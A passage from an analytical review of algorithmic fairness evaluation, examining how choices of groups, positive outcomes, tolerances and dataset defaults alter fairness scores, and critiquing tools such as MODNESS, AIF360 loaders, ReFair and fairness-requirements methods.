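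The proposed remedy is to publish the whole distribution of scores. This takes little work for a finished model, since nobody has to retrain it. But someone still has to choose the evaluations, and a company could get a narrow range by leaving out a grouping that gives an unfavorable score.

### How much of the movement is noise

Some of the 0.9 range is probably due to chance, so it may overstate how much bias the choice of groups can hide. Nine groups make 36 pairs, and the score reflects only the pair that is furthest apart. Some groups are also very small. The two smallest racial groups together made up 0.33% of the training data, and the smallest made up about 0.01%. In a test set of 30,000 people, a 0.01% share would be three people.

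Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of the people with public insurance in every group, so there is no true gap. If a group has only two such people in the test data, the model has a 36% chance of identifying both and a 16% chance of identifying neither. So in just over half of samples, the group's measured true positive rate is 0% or 100%, which differs from the other groups' 60% by at least 40 points. Testing only on San Francisco makes the small groups even smaller.

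The perfect scores are just as suspect. Two large groups will hardly ever have identical error rates. A difference of exactly zero is more likely when very few people are left in the comparison, or when the model gives everyone in a small subset the same prediction.

Another of the study's results fits this explanation. Of the nine design choices, the method of dividing records into training and test data explained the largest share of the variation in scores (37.5%). It would be strange for fairness to depend on this unless a handful of people in the test data determined the score. Simson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, which rules out a fluke of one particular split but not noise, because tiny groups would be noisy in every split.

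The range also includes good and bad evaluations on equal terms. It depends only on its two extremes, so one bad evaluation can widen it. Simson and colleagues included the option of leaving groups out because they had seen it in published work, though they strongly discourage it. They also studied a single dataset, and their general claim is only that such choices can matter.

So the 0.9 is weak evidence of how much bias a regrouping would hide among large groups, but it is a good reason not to trust a single published score, which is unreliable whether the cause is the definition or the sample size. Dropping the small groups would make the score more stable, but it would leave out the people in them. *MESD* (2026) compares how stable the explanations of a model's predictions are across groups. It uses a statistical correction called shrinkage, which pulls the estimates for small groups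 towards an overall value. This reduces false alarms but can also understate a real problem in a small group.

### More than two outcomes, more than one attribute

With three or more outcomes, the choice of positive outcome can change the size of the statistical parity gap as well as its sign. Grazioso and colleagues tested this on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, by combining income and education into three classes. They trained one model to predict the class, then treated each class in turn as the outcome and merged the other two. These are the gaps between men and women:

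| Outcome counted | Statistical parity | Equalised odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, low education | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Low income, high education | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| High income | 0.27 | 0.18 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the model passes both tests in the first row and fails both in the others, although its predictions are the same in every row. When Grazioso and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each outcome, the statistical parity gaps in the first two rows moved further apart, to 0.02 and 0.34.

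The statistical parity column gives the gaps as absolute values, but each sex's shares of the three classes add up to 100%, so the signed gaps must sum to zero. Since 0.05 plus 0.27 is 0.32, one sex is 32 points ahead for the class in the middle row and behind for the other two. An analyst who saw only the absolute values for the first and last rows couldn't tell which sex was ahead. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of the gap for this reason, and treats identifying the favoured group as essential to an audit.

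Grazioso and colleagues also divided students into four groups by gender and international status. The largest gap in statistical parity was 0.39 when the outcome was dropping out, 0.27 when it was still being enrolled, and 0.41 when it was graduating. A college that tested only for "still enrolled" would find a gap about two-thirds as large as the one for graduation. The test is reasonable for students because a college cares about all three outcomes. The Adult classes are more artificial because no one decides to assign a person to "low income with high education".

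In a larger experiment, *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) varied both the data and the sensitive attribute. They assembled 44 datasets in a collection called FairGround and paired each with its sensitive attributes, one at a time and in many cases two at a time, which gave 136 scenarios. In each scenario they ran seven methods for reducing bias and an uncorrected model, all with five random seeds, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best, and the rankings changed considerably between scenarios. A bank that picked a method because it worked well for sex in someone else's data would have little assurance that it would work for age in its own data.

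The experiment is less useful for isolating the effect of the definition, because most comparisons between scenarios change the dataset along with the attribute, and datasets differ in size, subject and quality.

### Changing what the model predicts

Before any of these choices, someone decides what the model should predict. For a loan this is fairly simple, but an employer who wants a model to find good employees has to define a good employee. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which the user writes two such definitions, each time using sliders to set how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint matter. For each definition, the program uses these weights to score real people's cognitive test results, labels 100 people from the top 15% as good employees, and trains a model to find similar people. It then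 shows the gender, age, education and nationality of the people each model would select.

Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often stark. There is no single effect size because the differences depend on where the user sets the sliders. The program also draws the 100 good employees at random from the top 15%, so part of the difference between two models could come from the draw. The program works well as a demonstration, but estimating the effect in real hiring would require employers' own definitions.

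The usual target in the Adult dataset is an income above $50,000. Earlier research had shown that this arbitrary threshold strongly affects accuracy for certain groups, which is partly why Simson, Pfisterer and Kern avoided the dataset.

Researchers have paid less attention to the target than to the model. Black, Naidu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) and found that most work concerned statistical modelling and little addressed how to formulate the problem. They also report a class exercise with 37 students. In a team working on organ transplants, some members set out to predict who *should* receive an organ and others who *would* receive one. A team working on housing named price discrepancies as the harm without saying who was harmed or compared with whom. This was only one university class, but the students had already studied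 machine learning and had just heard a lecture on the subject.

### Groups made from initials

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reports strong disagreement between fairness metrics in face recognition. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z). Alsayed discloses this and presents the study as a test of the metrics. Because the groups are not demographic, the results don't show whether face recognition treats women or ethnic minorities worse.

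The test of the metrics also has problems. In the results for individual groups, accuracy falls from the first group to the last while both kinds of error rise, so all three measures put the groups in the same order. Yet Alsayed's index of disagreement, which is zero when metrics agree perfectly, was between 1.10 and 1.14 for the same recognition model. This may be partly because the formula compares the measures' values and rankings without reversing the accuracy scale, although high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. The formula gives about 0.91 when applied to the published accuracies and error rates, but about 0.02 when the accuracy scale is reversed.

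The published figures are also inconsistent with each other. The first group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, so its accuracy must lie between 95% and 97%, but the paper gives 90%. The formal results in the previous section are much better evidence that metrics can conflict.

### The definitions that come with the data

The definition also changes by accident, because people who use a well-known dataset often take its groups ready-made. *AI Fairness 360*'s toolkit, AIF360, includes loaders, functions that read in a dataset and attach default groups and a favourable label. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the toolkit's versions of the COMPAS, German credit, Adult and Bank Marketing datasets. Bank Marketing records a Portuguese bank's attempts to sell term deposits.

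d'Aloisio and colleagues use the same four datasets as test cases for MODNESS. They took the groups and outcomes from earlier papers, but their definitions differ from the toolkit's.

| Dataset | AIF360: unprivileged | AIF360: favourable label | d'Aloisio: unprivileged | d'Aloisio: positive outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Men; non-white people | No reoffending | Non-white men | No reoffending |
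| German credit | Women; people of 25 or under | Good credit risk | Women | Credit granted |
| Adult | Women; non-white people | Income over $50,000 | Non-white women | Income over $50,000 |
| Bank Marketing | Under 25, or 60 and over | Subscribes | Over 25 | Subscribes |

For Adult, AIF360 compares groups by race and by sex separately, while d'Aloisio and colleagues combine the two. White women are unprivileged in AIF360's comparison by sex and privileged in its comparison by race, but they are not in the unprivileged group in the combined version. For German credit, one definition of the outcome is being a good credit risk, which is an assessment of the applicant, and the other is being granted credit, which is a decision by the bank.

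The sources also contain small inconsistencies that change which groups are compared. For COMPAS, a usage example in the AIF360 documentation makes men the privileged group, against the toolkit's own default. Anyone who copies the example reverses the sign of every difference between the sexes. A second COMPAS loader in AIF360 can compare white people with African-Americans only, instead of with all non-white people. d'Aloisio and colleagues describe COMPAS as biased against non-white women, then name non-white men as the unprivileged group in the next sentence. In German credit, a 25-year-old is unprivileged in one AIF360 loader and privileged in another.

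### Who is privileged in Bank Marketing

The most serious disagreement is over which age group is privileged in the Bank Marketing dataset. In an earlier AIF360 default, the privileged group was people aged 25 and over, following the German credit data. In the current default and a second AIF360 loader, it is people aged 25 to 59. D'Aloisio and colleagues define people over 25 as the unprivileged group, which implies that younger people are privileged.

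| Age of customer | AIF360, earlier | AIF360, current | d'Aloisio and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Unprivileged | Unprivileged | Privileged |
| 40 | Privileged | Privileged | Unprivileged |
| 70 | Privileged | Unprivileged | Unprivileged |

None of these three customers has the same status under all three definitions. The toolkit cites *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) as the source of its current split, but the survey includes 60-year-olds in the privileged group and the toolkit does not. The survey also lists studies that use marital status instead of age, so the choice of attribute varies too.

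The records do show that people under 25 subscribe more often. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the rates in its training data as 18.75% for that group and 11.1% for everyone else. Under the toolkit's earlier default, which treats the young as unprivileged, the statistical parity difference is about +0.08 in their favour. Under d'Aloisio and colleagues' definition, the same records give about −0.08, and the aim would be to raise older people's rate towards that of the young.

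The current split has a similar problem. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) reports that 33.87% of people aged 25 to 60 subscribed, compared with 10.12% of people outside that range. But it counts only 1,978 people inside the range and 39,210 outside it, while the survey found that about 96% of customers were between 25 and 60. The two group labels are almost certainly swapped. If so, people outside the range, whom the toolkit calls unprivileged, received the favourable label more than three times as often as people inside it.

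These counts support d'Aloisio and colleagues over the toolkit's earlier default if the privileged group is defined as the one that gets the favourable label more often. They don't help if it is defined as the group that banks have historically favoured, because they record one bank's telephone sales from 2008 to 2013. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) raises the same difficulty by asking whether foreign workers in Denmark would be the privileged group if the requirements that apply to them meant that they earned more than Danish citizens. Payroll data could confirm that they earned more, but wouldn't settle whether that makes them the privileged group.

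If the deposit was a poor product, the students and pensioners, who bought it at higher rates, lost out, and the privileged group changes again. The dataset records whether each customer bought the deposit, but not what happened to their money.

Recalculation can show how much a conclusion depends on the definition, but not which definition to use. Even if all 28 scores for a census model had been close to zero, they wouldn't have shown that the model was fair to women or to disabled people, because they all compared people by race.

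## Modelling languages that record the definition before data are loaded

Standard datasets in AIF360 come with the groups and favourable label already chosen, and the Bank Marketing defaults show how easily these can be wrong. d'Aloisio and colleagues want the people who understand the decision to write the definition before anyone opens a dataset. Their tool, MODNESS, provides a small formal language for writing the definition and generates a Python program from it that tests for bias. This is model-driven engineering, in which people describe software at a high level and a generator writes the code.

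### From a definition to a program

d'Aloisio and colleagues demonstrate the tool on their university that worries about bias against women. Its model has two layers:

| Entry | Bias definition | Location in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | Education | |
| Source of bias | Wrong sampling | |
| Sensitive variable | Gender | Column "sex" |
| Privileged group | Men | sex = 1 |
| Unprivileged group | Women | sex = 0 |
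| Positive outcome | Admission | Column "admitted" = 1 |

The middle column is the bias definition, which the domain and legal experts can write without a data scientist. The right-hand column belongs to a separate analysis, in which the data scientist maps each item to its place in a particular dataset. A second university whose dataset uses different column names could keep the definition and replace only this mapping.

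The analysis also needs a condition stated in words, a metric, the metric's ideal value and a tolerance. Here the condition is that everyone should have the same chance of admission, whatever their gender. The metric is statistical parity, with an ideal value of 0 and a tolerance of 0.2. The generated program reads the records and calculates the difference in admission rates. It prints "Biased" if the difference is larger than 0.2 in either direction, and "Fair" otherwise.

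The result was −0.15, within the limit of 0.2, so the program labelled the admissions fair. That limit is very lenient for a selective university. One that admitted 18% of men and no women would have a gap of only 0.18, and the program would still print "Fair". d'Aloisio and colleagues cite earlier work on disparate impact for the 0.2, so it may come from the four-fifths rule. But that rule limits the ratio of the two rates, which would be zero here, so the university would fail it.

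Writing the definition down separately is still better than leaving it as a default inside a data loader. A lawyer who can't read Python could open the file and object that the university should have compared age groups too. But the file has no entry for who chose the groups or why, so a reader can't tell whether it labels men as privileged because of history, the law or the university's own figures. It also has room for only one positive outcome, so a lender couldn't record that a loan helps borrowers who repay and harms those who default.

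The entry for the source of bias is odd, because the experts have to fill it in before anyone has found any bias. The university's definition lists wrong sampling as the source, but the program then finds no bias.

### Unpopular libraries as an unprivileged group

The second running example is a system that recommends Java libraries, ready-made pieces of code, to programmers. The sensitive variable is popularity, the unprivileged group is "unpopular libraries" and the positive outcome is a recommendation. A library is popular if it appears in more projects than 80% of the others do, and the system recommends those that rank in the top 20%. The metric, called coverage, is the share of recommended libraries that are unpopular:

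coverage = unpopular libraries recommended / all libraries recommended

Coverage was 0.29, against an ideal value of 1.0, and the program printed "Biased".

This stretches the concept of a positive outcome a long way, since a positive outcome is supposed to benefit whoever receives it and a library gains nothing from a recommendation. Its author might gain users, and a programmer might find something useful. d'Aloisio and colleagues say of a similar case that a little-used library may work better with new hardware or run faster than the popular ones. But the programmer doesn't belong to either of the groups in the definition. Some libraries are also popular because they work well, so favouring unpopular ones can leave the programmer with worse suggestions.

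The ideal value is also a problem, because coverage reaches 1.0 only when the system recommends no popular libraries. This is equivalent to admitting only women in the university example. About 80% of the libraries are unpopular by definition, so a system that recommended popular and unpopular libraries at the same rate would have a coverage of about 0.8.

A similar case is a recommender for Arduino projects (Arduino is a family of small programmable circuit boards), with data on 5,547 projects. d'Aloisio and colleagues define two groups as unprivileged, projects with few views and projects with few "respects", which are expressions of appreciation from users. They describe respects as explicit feedback on quality, so a recommender that seldom suggests projects with few respects may be working as intended, and it's hard to see why those projects should be called unprivileged.

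Popularity bias can be a defect in a recommender, and being able to express it makes a modelling language more flexible. But in these cases "privileged" and "unprivileged" only label items with high and low counts. The experts would still have to say who is better off when the counts change.

The library program also tests coverage against the wrong threshold. It should print "Biased" when coverage falls more than 0.2 below the ideal of 1, which means below 0.8. Instead it adds the tolerance and prints "Biased" for anything below 1.2. Coverage is a share and can't exceed 1, so the program labels every recommender biased, including one that reaches the ideal. d'Aloisio and colleagues also give 1.2 as the target in their results, so this isn't just a misprint in the code. A measured value of 0.29 would fail the correct test too.

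### What other tools allow

d'Aloisio and colleagues built MODNESS after reviewing earlier tools and finding that hardly any let users define bias for a new domain. They searched software-engineering conferences and journals for work on fairness that automated some of the assessment. The first version of the review, from April 2024, covered 23 works. The revised version has 26 according to the text and 27 according to the table. They compared the tools on six features:

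- whether the tool handles group bias, individual bias or both
- whether users can define bias for a domain, independently of any dataset or analysis
- whether users can add their own metrics
- whether users can combine metrics
- whether the tool automates the assessment
- whether the tool is publicly available

Only five tools handle both kinds of bias. Two of them, ASTRAEA and FairML, are marked as supporting a definition of bias for a specific domain. Themis and Fairway allow new metrics, and only MANILA can combine them.

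ASTRAEA tests software that processes language. Its user writes a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, that includes sensitive attributes such as gender. For example, a grammar could produce pairs of sentences that differ only in using "he" or "she". The tool generates test sentences from the grammar, runs the software on them and identifies which features lead to unfair results. Because users write the grammar, they can define kinds of bias that the tool's makers never considered. But ASTRAEA is one of only three tools in the review without a public version.

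FairML is closer to MODNESS. Users describe the bias and the test in a dedicated language, and a decision tree helps them choose among AIF360's metrics. The tool then produces a specification that they can adjust. In MANILA, users instead pick models, correction methods and metrics from a menu. Rules exclude combinations that won't run, and the tool generates the experiment in Python. It can also combine several metrics into one number, such as their mean or minimum.

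d'Aloisio and colleagues are inconsistent about FairML. They tick domain definitions for it in the review, credit only ASTRAEA with them in the text, and later mark FairML down for lacking them.

The review is also a limited comparison, because the feature at issue, a definition separate from any dataset or analysis, is the one that MODNESS adds. It's not surprising that older tools lack it. The review also leaves out AIF360, even though AIF360 accepts any column as the sensitive attribute and any value as the favourable label. The programs that MODNESS generates rely on this flexibility when they pass the groups to AIF360 and use its metrics. With a few lines of code, an analyst could already have measured whether a recommender neglects unpopular libraries. MODNESS adds a separate place to state the definition and saves the analyst from writing the code.

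### Five test cases

To evaluate MODNESS, d'Aloisio and colleagues modelled five cases themselves and repeated the familiar ones in FairML and MANILA. They ran the German credit test before and after applying a method for reducing bias in the data.

| Case and metric | FairML | MANILA | MODNESS | MODNESS verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Biased |
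| German credit, equal opportunity | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.25 | Biased |
| German credit after correction | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | Fair |
| University, statistical parity | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.15 | Fair |
| Java libraries, coverage | – | – | 0.29 | Biased |
| Arduino projects by views, cross-entropy | – | – | 0.31 | Biased |
| Arduino projects by respects, cross-entropy | – | – | 0.28 | Biased |

FairML and MANILA couldn't express the last two cases, which need metrics from research on recommender systems. In the other cases, the three tools give similar values. They all take their metrics from AIF360, so this agreement mainly shows that each tool passed the data on correctly. d'Aloisio and colleagues attribute the small differences to different splits of the data into training and test sets. Such a difference could change the verdict in the first German credit test. Under MODNESS's rule, a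 gap counts as biased only if it exceeds 0.2, so FairML's value of −0.20, as printed, would pass and the other two would fail.

They also scored the tools out of three on what users can express and on how much the tool automates. For expression, FairML scored 0, MANILA 1 and MODNESS 3. These scores are based on the same features as the review, so they repeat its finding. For automation, FairML and MANILA scored 3, and MODNESS scored 2 because it gives users no guidance on what to specify. That weakness is more serious than the one-point difference suggests, because admissions staff and lawyers are meant to write the definitions and may never have written one before.

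d'Aloisio and colleagues conclude that MODNESS correctly detected the bias in all the cases. But they took the groups and positive outcomes from earlier papers, so the evaluation tests whether the tool can carry out a given definition. It doesn't test whether experts would arrive at a sensible definition with the tool's help.

### Mistakes that the language let through

COMPAS is a hard test of the two-layer design because the definition uses two attributes at once. d'Aloisio and colleagues describe the program as biased against non-white women, but they compare non-white men with white women, which leaves out both non-white women and white men. The score of 0.30 therefore can't support their description of whom the program disadvantages.

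The mapping to the data doesn't match the definition. As printed, the model maps "non-white men" to the values for female and male, which nobody in the dataset has together, and omits race. It maps "white women" to the values for male and white, which describe white men. The text also gives the positive outcome as 1, while the model correctly uses 0, the value for people who don't reoffend.

These may be copying errors, and the researchers may have calculated the published score with the right groups. The errors still matter because a formal language ought to catch them. In MODNESS, each value in the dataset is linked to a value in the definition. A program could follow those links and stop with an error if "non-white men" had a different race or gender in the data than in the definition. This check is worth adding because splitting the model into two layers allows them to be inconsistent.

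A data scientist can also pick the wrong metric if the experts misunderstand its description. d'Aloisio and colleagues classify statistical parity as a "separation" definition of fairness and equal opportunity as an "independence" one, citing *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022). These names are usually reversed, with statistical parity classed as independence and equalised odds as separation. A legal expert who asked for "separation" in the usual sense could therefore get a test that ignores whether applicants were qualified.

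All of these mistakes are in the revised paper. They weaken the claim that the evaluation demonstrates correctness, but not the case for writing definitions down. Arguably they strengthen that case, since a reader can find them only because the models are public.

### Choosing the groups from the result

MODNESS is meant to have experts define the groups before anyone measures bias. But when d'Aloisio and colleagues explain why they took their groups from earlier papers, they describe a different order for normal use. Analysts would start with candidate attributes, such as those that regulations protect, and an outcome considered positive. They would then identify the groups from the results of the fairness assessment, even though the assessment cannot run without those groups.

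The confusion comes from how the paper defines the groups. In the first version, privileged groups "are favoured by the system" and unprivileged groups face discrimination from it. A fair system would then have no privileged group, so an expert who enters one has already judged the system unfair. In the revised version, privileged groups are those the system may favour, so the entry is a hypothesis to test.

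How much the circularity matters depends on which choices the analyst bases on the figures. If the university has already decided to compare men and women, waiting for the figures before calling one group privileged does little harm. The program ignores the sign of the gap, so swapping the labels would not change the result. The labels do matter for a one-sided metric like coverage, and for any later correction that gives extra favourable decisions to the group marked as unprivileged.

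Picking the attribute after seeing the results is riskier. Suppose the university compares applicants by ten attributes, none of which affects admission, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the tolerance by luck. The chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the university then defines bias by that attribute and runs the program on the same records, the program is certain to report bias. Choosing an attribute because its gap is small would be fairness hacking.

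Looking at the data first is still reasonable, because experts don't always know in advance whom a system disadvantages. The university could search one year's records for gaps, write the definition, and then test it on the next year's records. These steps match Barocas and colleagues' distinction between exploratory and confirmatory evaluation. MODNESS could handle the confirmatory stage as it is, but the language doesn't record whether the definition came before the measurement. Since the definition is a text file, ordinary version control could record when someone wrote it and whether they changed it after seeing the result.

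### Who has used these languages

No domain or legal expert took part in the evaluation of MODNESS. D'Aloisio and colleagues wrote all the models, and they leave a usability study for future work, once they have built a web interface. The tool would currently be hard for an admissions officer to use, because it requires installing Java, the Eclipse programming environment and two add-ons, then starting a second copy of Eclipse from within the first.

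There is little sign that others have taken it up. Ecosyste.ms' *modness*, a catalogue entry for the code, lists no bookmarks from other users, no copies and no reported problems, and the code's only two contributors are authors of the paper. This evidence is weak, because people can download code without leaving a trace, but none of it suggests wider use.

A later paper, d'Aloisio's *MANILA* (June 2025), presents a web application that needs less programming. The application's rules keep users from building experiments that end in an error message. Those rules wouldn't have caught the COMPAS mistakes, because an experiment that compares the wrong groups still runs without an error.

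*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) presents a more general language, which *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) develops further. A model in this language lists agents, the resources they can receive, and attributes of both. An outcome records who received what, and a fairness measure scores that outcome from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

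The loan example has six applicants, A to F, and D, E and F have a protected attribute. If A, B, E and F get loans, two of the three applicants in each group succeed, so the outcome passes the group test. This test doesn't require anyone to specify which group is privileged, because it only checks whether the two rates are equal to within 1%. The individual test requires that applicants who match on a relevant attribute get the same decision. B and C both have that attribute but only B gets a loan, so the outcome fails the individual test.

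The language also replaces the single positive outcome with a value for each resource, and the value can differ from person to person. A lender could therefore record that a loan is worth less to someone who will default than to someone who will repay. This language is therefore closer than MODNESS to the approach of valuing each combination of decision and repayment.

The modeller still has to decide whom to count, such as families or children. Mendez and Kampik use Australia's child care subsidy as an example. Dividing the budget equally among families would give each family about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally among children would give about 896 per child. A family with one child would get more from the first split, and a family with three would get more from the second. The government instead pays a higher share of the fees for families with lower incomes.

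A more general language doesn't prevent reversed scales either. In their COMPAS example, Mendez and Kampik score the system by the correlation between being wrongly rated high risk and belonging to the protected group. The score is 0 when there is no correlation, which their definition treats as unfair, and 1 when the correlation is perfect, which it treats as fair. They present the measure as equalised odds, but it covers only false positives. The reversed scale looks like an oversight, because elsewhere they invert the Gini index, a measure of inequality, so that 1 means fair.

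Their software, Tiles, builds a measure by connecting blocks and checks that each block's output is the right type for the next. It would reject a list of people where the next block needs numbers. A reversed score would pass the check because it is still a number between 0 and 1. To prevent that mistake, the modeller would have to declare which end of the scale is good and add a test case with a known answer, such as an outcome with no errors in either group. Mendez and Kampik acknowledge that they rely on toy examples and generally applicable measures, and suggest case studies with real-world users as future work.

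MBFair, a method by Ramadan, Konersmann and colleagues, checks diagrams of a software design for discrimination before anyone writes the code. In their user study, analysts who inspected the diagrams by hand had a 46% chance of overlooking real discrimination. This is good evidence that people need help finding discrimination in a design. We can't conclude from it whether a formal language helps them choose the right groups and outcome, because finding a violation is a different task from deciding what counts as one.

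*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) outlines a plan to connect the two tasks by helping engineers write verifiable requirements, then checking the design and code against them. Even a small experiment on MODNESS would be informative. Researchers could give admissions officers and lawyers the same case, have half of them write the definition in MODNESS and half on paper, and see which group's definitions contain more contradictions.

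## Written requirements and records of the decision

Tools such as MODNESS can encode a definition only after someone has settled it. Software teams usually write down what a system must do in ordinary sentences, called requirements, before building a formal model or loading data. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan and colleagues give an example of a bad requirement, under which the developers of a loan system must ensure that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background".

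### Making the requirement testable

An engineer can't test this requirement. "Treated fairly" could refer to approval rates, false positives or something else. "Financial background" could cover income, employment history and place of residence, any of which can stand in for a protected characteristic. The requirement also doesn't account for lending law. Taken literally, it would make lenders disregard applicants' finances, which would leave very little to judge them by.

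Ramadan and colleagues want a fairness requirement to name at least four things:

1. the people it protects
2. the protected characteristics that the system should not normally use to distinguish between them
3. the attributes that the system may use for a good reason, even if this leads to discrimination (a licensing authority may refuse to let blind people take a driving test)
4. the notion of fairness, such as equal opportunity

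For the lender with 400 applicants, a requirement that names all four might read:

> The system must not put personal loan applicants at a disadvantage because of their sex. It may use income, existing debts and repayment history, even if these differ between men and women. Among applicants who would repay, it must approve men and women at the same rate.

The lender's model passes, since it approves 90% of creditworthy men and 90% of creditworthy women.

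A requirement that permits the use of an attribute should state which decision the permission covers. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one program checks identities and the risk of money laundering. The bank has a legal reason to use nationality and place of birth in these checks. But the program passes its risk score to a second program that sets credit limits, where the same reason may not apply.

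The four items include neither the positive outcome nor the tolerance. The rewritten requirement mentions approval only because equal opportunity needs an outcome, and nobody had to explain who benefits from approval. Without a tolerance, the system would fail the requirement if it approved 90 of the 100 creditworthy men and 89 of the 100 creditworthy women.

A very small tolerance causes trouble too. Suppose a model really does approve 90% of creditworthy applicants of each sex, and the lender checks 100 men and 100 women. By luck alone, the measured gap will exceed 5 points about one time in five, but it will exceed 10 points only about one time in a hundred. With so few applicants, 10 points is the more sensible limit. The lender also needs a way to find out who would have repaid among the people it refused. The last sentence of the requirement could become:

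> Approval is the positive outcome. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates for men and women must be within 10 percentage points of each other. To judge whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender will use credit-bureau records of loans they got elsewhere.

Ramadan and colleagues plan to help engineers write such sentences with templates of fixed text and slots to fill in. A database of fairness concepts and legal rules would suggest what to put in the slots. Their paper is a roadmap, so nobody can yet judge whether the approach works.

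### How practitioners define fairness in writing

The vague sentence about loans is an invented example, but published advice is often no more precise. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, examined blog posts, reports and technical articles that had not gone through peer review. In July 2025 they ran four Google searches and took the top 100 results from each. Of these 400 addresses, they kept 65 documents and extracted 686 passages, 78 of which concerned the definition of fairness requirements. These were the five most common kinds of definition:

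| Definition of fairness | Passages | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-discrimination or equal treatment | 18 | 13 |
| Dependent on context, ethics or norms | 18 | 11 |
| Relative to sensitive attributes | 13 | 10 |
| Formal, causal or model-based | 9 | 8 |
| Statistical, such as equal rates across groups | 8 | 5 |

Only 5 of the 65 documents contained a statistical definition, and only 10 contained either a statistical or a formal one. Some documents appear in more than one row. Even these definitions can leave most decisions open. For example, one passage gives the standard definition of equal opportunity, which doesn't tell a lender which groups to compare or how large a gap to accept.

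Nguyen and colleagues also found that 55 passages in the documents covered training models and reducing their bias, but only 14 covered requirements and policy. There was little overlap between passages that define fairness and passages about how to manage it during development.

The study applied its categories loosely, counting advice to keep system logs as fairness monitoring and a description of social scoring as a definition of fairness. The number of usable definitions may be even lower than it reported. A bank's internal specifications wouldn't turn up in a Google search, so the study is better evidence of the advice available to engineers than of what companies require of their own systems.

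### Suggesting sensitive attributes automatically

Software could suggest attributes to engineers who don't know which ones to name. *ReFAIR* (Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called ReFair that starts from user stories, which are one-sentence requirements written from a user's point of view. In one example, a marketer wants to find customers with similar preferences in order to send them personalised messages.

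ReFair first classifies the story's field of application, here finance and marketing. It then predicts which machine-learning tasks the system will involve, such as clustering. An existing catalogue, based on more than 250 datasets from fairness research, links fields and tasks to sensitive attributes. ReFair returns the attributes linked to both the field and the tasks. For the marketer, these are working activity, age, gender, geography, sex and race.

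Ferrara and colleagues couldn't find a suitable collection of real user stories, so they had ChatGPT write them. After discarding about 3,000, they kept 12,401 stories from 34 fields. They asked 150 practitioners to rate a sample of 375 stories without revealing that ChatGPT wrote them, and the average scores for clarity, realism and usefulness were about 4 out of 5 or higher.

The best classifiers scored 98% on the field and 90% on the tasks, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The recommended attributes were exactly right for 11,969 stories, or 97%. (A summary in the same paper gives 90%, but the counts support the higher figure.)

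These scores don't show whether ReFair recommends the right attributes, because Ferrara and colleagues took the correct answers from the same catalogue that ReFair uses for its recommendations. If ReFair classifies a story correctly, its recommendation counts as correct even if the catalogue omits an attribute that matters. The stories were also easy to classify, because the instructions to ChatGPT named the field and the technique, and the marketer's story contains the phrase "nearest neighbor search".

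Ferrara and colleagues also collected 119 requirements written by 20 machine-learning engineers. They had no correct answers to score these against, but found that ReFair worked poorly on the generic requirements written by engineers who didn't know the field well, who are also the ones who most need its help.

The catalogue has serious gaps for a lender. The list for the marketer omits marital status, though US law forbids lenders to discriminate by it. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that laws can affect which attributes are sensitive and leave that judgment to the requirements engineer. ReFair also identifies only the attributes. It might identify age as sensitive, but not where to divide the age groups or whether approval is good for the applicant.

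### Negotiating the requirement

Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose that the people affected help make the choice. Their process, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), has nine stages, numbered 0 to 8. At stage 0, the development team identifies everyone the system would affect, including vulnerable groups, and agrees with their representatives on what fairness should achieve. The representatives can also conclude that the system isn't needed, in which case the team shouldn't build it.

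The next stages cover users' needs, the makeup of the team and the design. The team then deals with bias in the data, the program and the tests. At stage 7 it publishes indicators of whether the system meets the agreed objectives, and at stage 8 it revisits those objectives. The team must also disclose a minimum set of its fairness decisions, so that people can decide whether to use the system.

For the lender, this would give borrowers a say before anyone labels approval as the positive outcome. But the lender's team still identifies the stakeholders, and so decides who gets that say. Curto and Comim recognise that powerful participants may dismiss what vulnerable groups tell them, and advise teams to plan for this before inviting anyone.

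They also limit what the parties can agree on. The outcome should at least satisfy demographic parity and negative dominance, which they illustrate with the rule that black applicants shouldn't make up the majority of rejected job applicants. The lender refuses 70 men and 100 women, so women make up 59% of its refusals. Even if the borrowers' representatives agreed that refusing people who can't repay protects those people, the model would still fail to meet this minimum.

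The same condition gives little protection to small groups. The larger lender refused 80% of group C, but those 80 people made up less than a tenth of its 840 refusals. Fixed minimums are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, since Curto and Comim criticise mathematical definitions as a mechanical view of fairness and want an agreement for each system instead.

### Requirements that change after release

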